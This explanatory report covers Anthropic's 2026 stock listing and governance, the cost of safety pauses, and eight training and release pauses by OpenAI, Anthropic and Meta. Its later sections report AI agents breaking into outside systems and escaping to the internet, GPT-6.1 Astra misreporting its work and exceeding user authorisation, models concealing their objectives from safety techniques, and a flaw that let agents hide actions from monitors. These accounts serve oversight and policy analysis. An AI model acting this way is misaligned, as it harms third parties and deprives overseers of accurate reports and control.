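SpaceX sold its shares at $135, which valued the company at about $1.77 trillion, and trading opened at $150, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale raised $75 billion, or $85.7 billion once the banks had used their option to sell extra shares. Each share combined the rocket and satellite businesses with xAI's Grok models. An investor who thought xAI careless about safety could not sell that part alone, so SpaceX's share price is almost no guide to how investors judge xAI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that the listing concentrated power with Musk, so voting wouldn't have helped such an investor much either.

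Anthropic sent the regulator a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June, which Anthropic (2026) said gave it "the option to go public". Axios thought OpenAI would probably publish its own S-1 before Anthropic priced its shares, so that investors could compare the two. But OpenAI postponed its listing on 12 September. Altman said the expectations of public investors could conflict with slowing down for safety.

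Anthropic went ahead with its listing. It published its S-1 on 26 October, added third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November, and priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. The company sold 956.4 million shares and its co-founders sold 23.6 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed near $97.

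At the offer price, Anthropic's existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. The more commonly cited $1.5 trillion also counts shares that the company may have to issue later, for example to employees. Both figures are below the $2 trillion that people had discussed in early October.

### Altman's reason and the alternatives

Altman's argument is plausible. A listed company reports its results every quarter, and its employees can see every day what their shares are worth. If OpenAI held back a model for two months, its revenue might miss investors' forecasts, its share price might fall, and some shareholders might sue, claiming the company had concealed the risk of a delay. Private investors trade less often and can agree in advance to put the mission first, as OpenAI's early investors did.

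However, public shareholders could not have voted OpenAI's directors out over a pause. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it ended the caps on investors' returns and gave them ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, but the Foundation kept the power to appoint directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, allowed the reorganisation subject to conditions. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop a release.

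These conditions are firmer than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests, and state officials can enforce them. A shareholder who sued OpenAI's directors for slowing down on safety grounds would therefore have a weak case. The pressure Altman described would have to come mainly through the share price, the value of employees' shares and the terms on which OpenAI could raise more money.

Investors might also have pressed for looser conditions. One critic told Fortune (2026) in June that if OpenAI's structure lowered its valuation in a listing, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. OpenAI stayed private, which postponed any such conflict.

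There are also financial explanations. OpenAI would have had to publish detailed costs and keep explaining them, when its finance chief already doubted it could afford them. High interest rates reduce what investors will pay for profits expected many years ahead, which hurts a company with large losses more than one close to breaking even.

A third possibility is that OpenAI saw AI shares falling and expected a poor price. The dates fit this explanation less well. Investors were still discussing a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic three weeks after OpenAI's announcement, so much of the fall probably came later. The fall better explains why OpenAI settled for less than the $30 billion or more it first sought from private investors in the autumn.

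That shortfall also weakens Altman's argument a little, because private investors have expectations too and can withhold their money. OpenAI avoided daily scrutiny from stock market investors, but it still had to persuade a smaller group of private ones that its growth would justify its costs.

Altman's reason and the financial ones could all be true, since a company that wants to keep the freedom to pause has even more reason to wait if it expects a poor price. OpenAI's later behaviour may show which mattered more. If it lists as soon as AI shares recover, without changing its safety plans, the market was probably the main reason. Altman's explanation becomes much more convincing if OpenAI stays private through a strong market and forgoes capital it could have raised on good terms. Anthropic's shares reached a record high in early December, but a listing takes months to prepare, so it is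 too early to apply this test.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic put the possible conflict on the cover of its S-1, where it describes "a novel capital and corporate governance structure" and its duty to balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. The risk factors take up 69,800 of the filing's 240,000 words (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*).

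Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. Some of its most specific warnings are about its own operations. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic says that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. A model that did not behave as intended could undermine that work or introduce flaws into its successors.

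Anthropic also reports that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. Its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline" as a result. According to CBS News, flaws that one model passes to the next could be "difficult to detect or remediate", and new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them properly. A shareholder who took these warnings seriously would want Anthropic to be able to stop.

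According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warns that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities even if this harms shareholders in the near term. In a draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic went further and said that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". These warnings give Anthropic some legal room to be careful, because an investor who bought shares after reading them will find it hard to claim that a later pause came as a surprise.

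The political risks in the filing include the Pentagon dispute, which Anthropic says could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. Customers might put off buying Claude or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among these risks.

Readers disagreed about how candid the filing is. Nolan calls its risk factors perhaps the wildest that any company has published before a listing. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats controlling its models as an ordinary technical problem. Both descriptions seem fair, because the warnings are extraordinary for a stock market filing but milder than what Amodei has said elsewhere. Nolan cites Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

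Anthropic also warns that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A company with that worry may say less about those risks over time.

Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects that the S-1 covers harm only where it might cost Anthropic money. His own register of AI risks has 103 entries, including cases of people wrongly accused by fraud-detection software and doctors who lost skills by relying on an algorithm. In the S-1, Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills. He proposes a second document on the harm to everyone else. His objection applies to prospectuses in general as much as to Anthropic, since securities law requires companies to inform the people who buy their shares. But Delaware law also requires a public benefit corporation to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct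 affects, and Chakravorti says that Anthropic's disclosures on this describe effort rather than results.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's seven co-founders own Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, however many shares Anthropic issues. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to cast those votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven can outvote all other shareholders combined on these matters. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes the filing's warning that buyers of the public Class A shares cannot change a result "regardless of how they vote".

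The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, Class T, with the right to elect four of the seven directors. For one of those seats, the Trust nominates the director but cannot appoint or remove anyone without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders expect to control, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report. Stock exchange rules ordinarily require independent directors on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power makes it a "controlled company", and that its president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee.

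| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Three board seats | The Trust |
| Three other board seats | Shareholders, with 50.1% of the votes in the founders' share |
| The seventh board seat | The Trust nominates; the nominating committee must consent |
| Whether to dismiss the chief executive | The board |
| Whether to overrule the Trust | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
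| Whether to sue over the public purpose | Shareholders who own at least $2 million of shares |

Suppose the founders want to release a model that the Trust thinks is too dangerous. The Trust can't forbid the release or dismiss Dario Amodei. It can replace three directors with people who share its view, but the three the founders elect may vote the other way. The seventh director then decides, so the result depends heavily on who holds that seat when the dispute begins. The Trust can't replace that director without the founders' agreement, and the founders can't install a friendlier one on their own because only the Trust can nominate one.

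The founders may also be able to overrule the Trust. Before the listing, critics worried mainly about investors' power over it. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. Fortune reported as late as June 2026 that a large enough majority of investors could terminate the Trust. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as giving the power to overrule it to the founders and employees together. Employees vote on such questions through a separate class of stock, Class E, which they receive mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

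If he is right, the listing made the Trust safer from outside investors but left it exposed to insiders. Employees who have pledged shares to charity may care more about the mission than most shareholders do, but they may agree with their managers more often than an outsider would. A higher share price also still gives them more to donate.

The founders' control protects them from being voted out, but they still have a financial reason to care about the share price. Each held between 241 and 246 million Class A shares at the end of September, including some options. At $83 a share, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion, so a 10% fall would reduce its value by about $2 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces their personal interest, but they may want the money just as much for good causes.

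Founder control can also shut out investors who want more caution. The Straits Times gives Meta as an example, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had raised the issue at annual meetings.

The arrangement will change when most of the founders have left and the Class F share disappears. Anthropic's directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to take over the board. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic then. He considers the Trust a good body for corporate governance but doubts that it is an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former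 White House official.

### Who can enforce the public purpose

The listing made it much easier for a shareholder to sue over Anthropic's public purpose. While the company was private, shareholders needed 2% of the shares to sue, which would have cost more than $20 billion. Once it was listed, $2 million of shares was enough. That was about 24,100 shares at the offer price, which even a small pension fund could afford.

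It is less clear that this helps safety. The directors' duty covers shareholders' financial interests as well as the public purpose, so an investor could use the same right to challenge a pause as too generous to the public. The Trust, whose share has no economic rights, probably could not sue and would have to rely on its power over the board.

This duty is untested at such a large company. Earlier listed public benefit corporations include the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, but neither had to weigh a catastrophe against a trillion dollars of shareholders' money. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come "when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, expects the disclosure that comes with a listing to matter as much as the formal structure, because Anthropic will have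 to answer investors' questions.

### What a pause would cost

Anthropic's November amendment contains enough figures for a rough estimate of what a safety pause would cost it.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion |
| The same, over a full year | $67.8 billion |
| Commitments due within a year of 30 September | $69.8 billion |
| All commitments | $895.4 billion |
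| Loss of 30% of revenue for a year | $20.4 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments on 30 September | $131.8 billion |
| The same, plus the money from the listing and private sale | About $237 billion |

The last figure is before bankers' fees and excludes what the co-founders received for their own shares. On these numbers, Anthropic could lose 30% of its revenue for a year and cover the gap with less than a tenth of its cash. A pause that only delayed one model would normally cost far less.

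The calculation omits several factors, some of which make it understate the cost of a pause. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in a single quarter, so the cost depends on the revenue Anthropic would have had without a pause, not on last quarter's revenue. One analyst already puts its annual revenue rate near $90 billion, and 30% of that is $27 billion. Customers who left during the pause might never return. Missing certain revenue conditions would also raise the interest on the notes that Anthropic can issue to Broadcom.

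Other omissions make a pause look too expensive. If customers bought less during a pause, Anthropic could cut back on the short-term computing that cost it $5 billion in the third quarter. *Anthropic-IPO*, a German report on the first day of trading, says the company blames its $567 million operating loss that quarter mainly on this expense. At the third quarter's rate, the saving could reach $20 billion a year, almost as much as the lost revenue.

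The largest omission is when the payments fall due. By mid-November, Anthropic's total commitments had risen to about $901 billion, of which about $71 billion was due within a year and about $452 billion by the end of 2030. After the first year, the payments due before 2031 average about $117 billion a year. If a pause lowered revenue by 30% and growth never resumed, Anthropic would take in about $47 billion a year, about $70 billion less than it owed. Its cash would cover that gap for roughly three years, leaving nothing for salaries.

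A shortage of money would therefore be a poor reason for Anthropic to refuse a pause of a few months in late 2026, but would much more plausibly explain reluctance to accept a long one, because the company has signed contracts that it can pay for only if it keeps growing fast. Cash raised in the listing gives it more time, but it plans to spend much of that on computing and infrastructure.

A pause might reduce Anthropic's market value by more than it reduces revenue. If it led investors to value the company 10% lower, shareholders would lose about $110 billion at the offer price, more than five times the $20 billion in the example. The lower share price would affect Anthropic's finances only when it next sold shares or used them to pay staff, but managers who watch the price would see a far higher cost than the accounts show.

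### How the market reacted

Investors had an early chance to react to a safety decision. By 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei had said that Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to strengthen security and make the model's behaviour more reliable. The shares opened at $96.62 and reached $98.85, 7.6% above their previous close of $91.88, according to MarketBeat's automated stock report *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*.

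| Date | Share price | News at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83 | Anthropic sets the offer price |
| 19 November | $111.50 at the opening, near $97 at the close | First day of trading |
| Within days | About $73 | Lowest price |
| 30 November | $98.85, up from $91.88 | Training delay; AI shares recover; investors expect index funds to buy |
| Early December | $123, then $125 overnight | Nasdaq announces that Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 index |

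This does not show that investors welcomed the delay. AI shares in general were recovering that day, and MarketBeat classed the news of the delay as neutral. It also mentioned Anthropic's expected entry into MSCI's stock indexes, which would make some funds buy the shares regardless of their views on its safety policy.

Economists separate such causes with an event study, which compares a share's movement after some news with the movement expected from the market that day. Suppose AI shares rose 3% on 30 November and Anthropic's shares usually moved one and a half times as much as the sector. The expected rise would be 4.5%, leaving 3.1 percentage points of the actual rise that might be due to the delay. But nobody could know how Anthropic's shares usually moved, because they had traded for less than two weeks. They had already fallen by about a third from the first trade and recovered about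 half of the loss, so a difference of 3 points could easily be chance.

Later prices are no easier to interpret. CoinGape's *Anthropic to Join Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* links the record price in December partly to Anthropic's work on cryptography and partly to its addition to the index. The supply of shares was also unusual. Most earlier holders have to wait up to 180 days before they can sell, and the founders up to a year, but the terms let holders sell about 3.6 billion shares sooner. Sales by employees could push the price down even in a week when the company's safety policy had not changed.

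The listing price is also weak evidence on whether investors value Anthropic less because of its public purpose, a possibility Axios raised in June. Strong demand suggests that any discount was too small to spoil the sale. But no ordinary company has the same models and customers to serve as a comparison, and analysts' targets and estimates ranged from $92 to $300 a share, which is too wide a range to detect a discount of 5% or 10%.

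Share prices are also a poor guide to catastrophic risk because shareholders can lose no more than they paid. An accident that did $10 trillion of damage would cost them no more than one that did just enough to bankrupt Anthropic. Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the worst cases, which would leave the victims to bear the rest. Mowshowitz writes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. An investor therefore gains nothing by paying more for a company that makes this outcome less likely, except where the same precautions also prevent smaller losses.

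The delay is better evidence than the price. Mowshowitz read the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, yet within two weeks of going public it postponed a training run on its own. Its new shareholders did not prevent this, and could not have, because they held only 49.9% of the votes between them. But the delay was a mild test of their patience, since Anthropic had more cash than ever and starting a training run in January instead of December took no product away from customers.

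## Pauses in training and release, July to December 2026

Anthropic's delayed training run was one of at least eight pauses that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the second half of 2026. All three had strong rivals and governments that wanted their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic also had enormous bills to pay. Their decisions are the best available test of whether developers can pause under such pressure. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face. Over the following months, all three companies disclosed further cases in which models reached systems without permission.

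### What the companies stopped

The pauses affected both main stages of training, as well as testing and release. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. In the second, reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and gets feedback on the results.

| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Known cost | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
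| OpenAI's first training pause, disclosed 18 August | The July incident | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | "Great cost and delays" to research; no figure | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI's slowdown of GPT-6 Astra, 7 August | Signs of Critical cyber capability | Parts of its development, and its release | Almost four weeks | No figure | New safeguards; release on 3 September |
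| Anthropic's halted tests and training environments, disclosed 31 August | Incidents in cyber evaluations, including its own | Outside cyber evaluations; riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the environments | No figure | Not known |
| Meta's delay of a Muse model, disclosed 15 September | Safety and security concerns | Release | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| OpenAI's second training pause, 20 September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | A "real competitive cost"; no figure | Repairs and tests of its defences |
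| OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Poor results in internal safety tests | Public release, planned for October | Permanent for this version | A missed launch | OpenAI will build later models on the same base |
| Anthropic's training delay, announced 30 November | No incident, by its own account | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | "Costly delays"; no figure | Anthropic must first be satisfied with its progress |
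| Anthropic's hold on releases, announced 30 November | Need for better detection of misuse | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended | "Costly delays"; no figure | Better detection |

The companies decided on all eight pauses themselves. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the Astra delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

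OpenAI's first pause began as an emergency on 20 July, when it shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in research, then let individual projects resume as they met new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued while the largest was on hold.

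Astra had no part in the July incident. OpenAI slowed Astra because early tests suggested that it had reached Critical, the highest threshold for cyberattacks in the company's Preparedness Framework. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model at that level and that the safeguards were good enough for release. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports tests designed to tempt models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. With its usual safeguards off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the tests and judged the results. It released Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

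GPT-6.1 Astra behaved less well than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done and going beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was, however, less likely to give up on a task too early. Jain said it was hard to train a model to push through obstacles while keeping it within its permissions (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

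The Astra slowdown may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic's delay of Mythos may be an earlier case. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*).

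### OpenAI's new safety rules

Before July, OpenAI monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest. By mid-August it required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol underwent reinforcement learning or evaluations that involve tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

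This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers. OpenAI could otherwise have used that extra computing for research or customers. The new rules therefore impose a continuing burden in addition to the one-off delay from the pauses.

OpenAI also said it would revise its Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the framework dates largely from December 2023 and that OpenAI considers it out of date for models that can hack without human help. In a September post about using AI for research, OpenAI promised to respond to unacceptable risks, including by slowing or stopping work on systems that it could not sufficiently safeguard. As worded, this promise does not depend on what rivals do, unlike the clause OpenAI added to the framework in 2025, though OpenAI decides which risks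 are unacceptable.

### What has resumed

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. It had first had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the internet, and OpenAI made repairs before resuming, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, published further findings from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

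Developers kept releasing new products throughout. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna during its second training pause, in the week before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI cancelled Astra, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

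At the end of November, Anthropic had not begun pretraining its next model. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company was also delaying its own staff's full use of a finished frontier model.

### The calls for a joint slowdown

In July more than 1,300 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by AI company employees calling for a joint slowdown, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September, the day OpenAI postponed its listing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slower progress because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and because the July incident had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

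He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can now directly observe models deceiving and cheating, so he expects an extra year or two to be very useful.

| Step | What it requires | Response by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside each company, with access like an employee's | Anthropic committed to it at once; OpenAI followed |
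| Democratic coordination | Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | No agreed limits; six companies promised to meet and set standards |
| Global coordination | Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian states, including China | The United States took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents |

Embedded evaluators would watch training as it happens, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. They should also be free to publish their main findings without the company editing them, according to 24 Chasa's *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави*, a Bulgarian account of the essay. To support a joint slowdown in the way Fudenberg and Koh suggest, the evaluators would have to report how fast a company was moving as well as whether it was careful.

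Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by late November, but Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given such evaluators the full access an employee would have. Both companies have trade secrets to protect, which makes the promise of full access harder to keep.

The second step needs governments because some agreements between competitors to slow down could break competition law. The most demanding form of the third step is a general slowdown or temporary halt. Amodei doubts governments can achieve this soon, since they would struggle to detect cheating. He also wants the United States to keep its lead over China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes his support for limits on chip exports and better protection against model theft.

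Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but neither reply was a commitment. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would protect people from misuse, but it would do little about the danger that most worried Amodei, which arises inside the companies. It could also make the race harder for outsiders to monitor, because they would not have used the most capable models.

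President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This is high enmity in the terms of the 2013 race model. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. If each government sees restraint as a way for the other to gain, the third step has little chance.

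Mark Zuckerberg disagreed for a different reason. On 15 September he suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own delay of a Muse model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. A common rule would add little if every developer reliably held back models that tested badly, but his example shows only that Meta did so once. It doesn't address companies that run weaker tests or ignore the results.

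### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Brockman for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic and Musk for xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

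- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure they don't hack other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee the work and see that problems are fixed.

None of the accord's four points requires a company to slow down or stop. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord is also voluntary, with no common auditor or standard testing method. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as accepting that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Zuckerberg, who had seen no need for a joint slowdown, called the accord a significant positive step.

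Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarises the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this light approach with Trump's June order on reviewing models before release. But the accord goes further than the June order in one way, because its controls apply during training, when the summer's incidents occurred.

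It added little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised embedded evaluators and had board committees for safety. It may change more at companies that had done neither, but only if they appoint auditors willing to report failures. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its task is to coordinate federal policy, not to check whether the six companies keep their commitments.

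### The proposals of 30 November

Two months after he signed the accord, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace of development. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait, with an exemption for safety work.

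Altman and Brockman published their own proposal a few hours later. They want the industry to agree on levels of capability that no developer may pass without adequate safeguards. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Under Amodei's plan, public agencies or licensed third parties could block a model.

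Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who would regulate it. Le Pogam also thought that rules designed for companies with large legal teams would let incumbents shut out everyone else. The unexplained export order of June gives some support to his first point. Even so, a law has become more likely since the Democrats' large gains in the November elections, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

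### Does competition make pausing impossible?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed training while rivals continued, so it is not literally true that no developer can stop unless its rivals do. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models twice, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on the day Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic put off its next training run while Google was releasing a series of models. OpenAI did not publicly invoke the clause that lets it relax its safeguards when a rival is careless. Anthropic delayed a model even though in February it had dropped its promise to pause.

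Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts low safety in such a close race, but it leaves out customers who value safety. Businesses don't want an AI agent that handles their files to misreport what it did, so GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were commercial problems as well as safety problems. Competition may even have made OpenAI more careful in this case, because its customers could have switched to Claude.

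The more modest claim that competition keeps pauses short is harder to dismiss. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company had a 90-day lead and its rivals didn't slow down, an 11-day pause would use up 12% of that lead, a six-week pause 47%, and a three-month pause all of it.

OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This is direct testimony that managers felt competitive pressure, but they gave it while arguing for common standards, and OpenAI published no figure for the cost.

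The pauses could also have been short because the repairs were quick. If OpenAI fixed its systems in 11 days, pausing for another month would not have made anyone safer. Blaming competition would require evidence that safety staff asked for more time and managers refused.

### Were the pauses too small to count?

Sceptics reply that these pauses were brief, covered only part of the work and followed public embarrassment. According to tbreak, Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge described what OpenAI disclosed in August as "safety by press release". She also questioned whether safeguards that companies choose for themselves can work if no government supervises them.

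The stops were partial, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling their existing models. These cases show that the companies would accept a delay to research, but not that they would accept a large fall in sales. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to such a sacrifice, but customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

Public incidents could explain some of these decisions. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed security failures, as did Anthropic's halt to its evaluations. But Anthropic says that no incident caused its training delay, and it held back Mythos months before the July break-in. OpenAI slowed Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, though the incidents had by then made every developer's mistakes more conspicuous and may have influenced those decisions too.

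Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a pause happened. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run, and that Anthropic alone will decide when it is ready to start. The best confirmation is Anthropic's S-1 of 26 October, in which the company told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a frontier model "for more than a month" to protect it from theft.

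This appears to be the same delay. If so, Anthropic decided on it before listing, which makes it weaker evidence of how much freedom a listed company has. It is better evidence that Anthropic would accept a delay when it needed investors' money, although one sentence in such a long list of risks was unlikely to deter many investors.

### Security, liability and official investigations

Self-interest alone could explain some of these stops. OpenAI's research systems were compromised in July, and almost any company would shut down a compromised service to protect its own data. The longer wait for the largest training run is better evidence of caution, because OpenAI had already resumed other work by then. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in better security, since a thief who copied its next model would have its most valuable product.

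Legal duties may have contributed. OpenAI wrote its framework voluntarily, but California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI's framework calls for stronger safeguards on a Critical model, so releasing Astra in early August without them could have exposed the company to civil penalties.

OpenAI also faced a lawsuit from Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who sued in June and later asked a judge for a temporary order restricting the company's new models until outsiders had checked them. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes the request as covering training, while Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* describes it as covering release. Uthmeier said that if Altman had meant what he said about slowing down, he could join the request. Anthropic had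 warned its investors of this kind of risk.

A Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents for the week that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of those organisations might have asked for compensation or complained to a regulator. Whatever the safety team thought, a general counsel would have advised against launching a model known to exceed its instructions.

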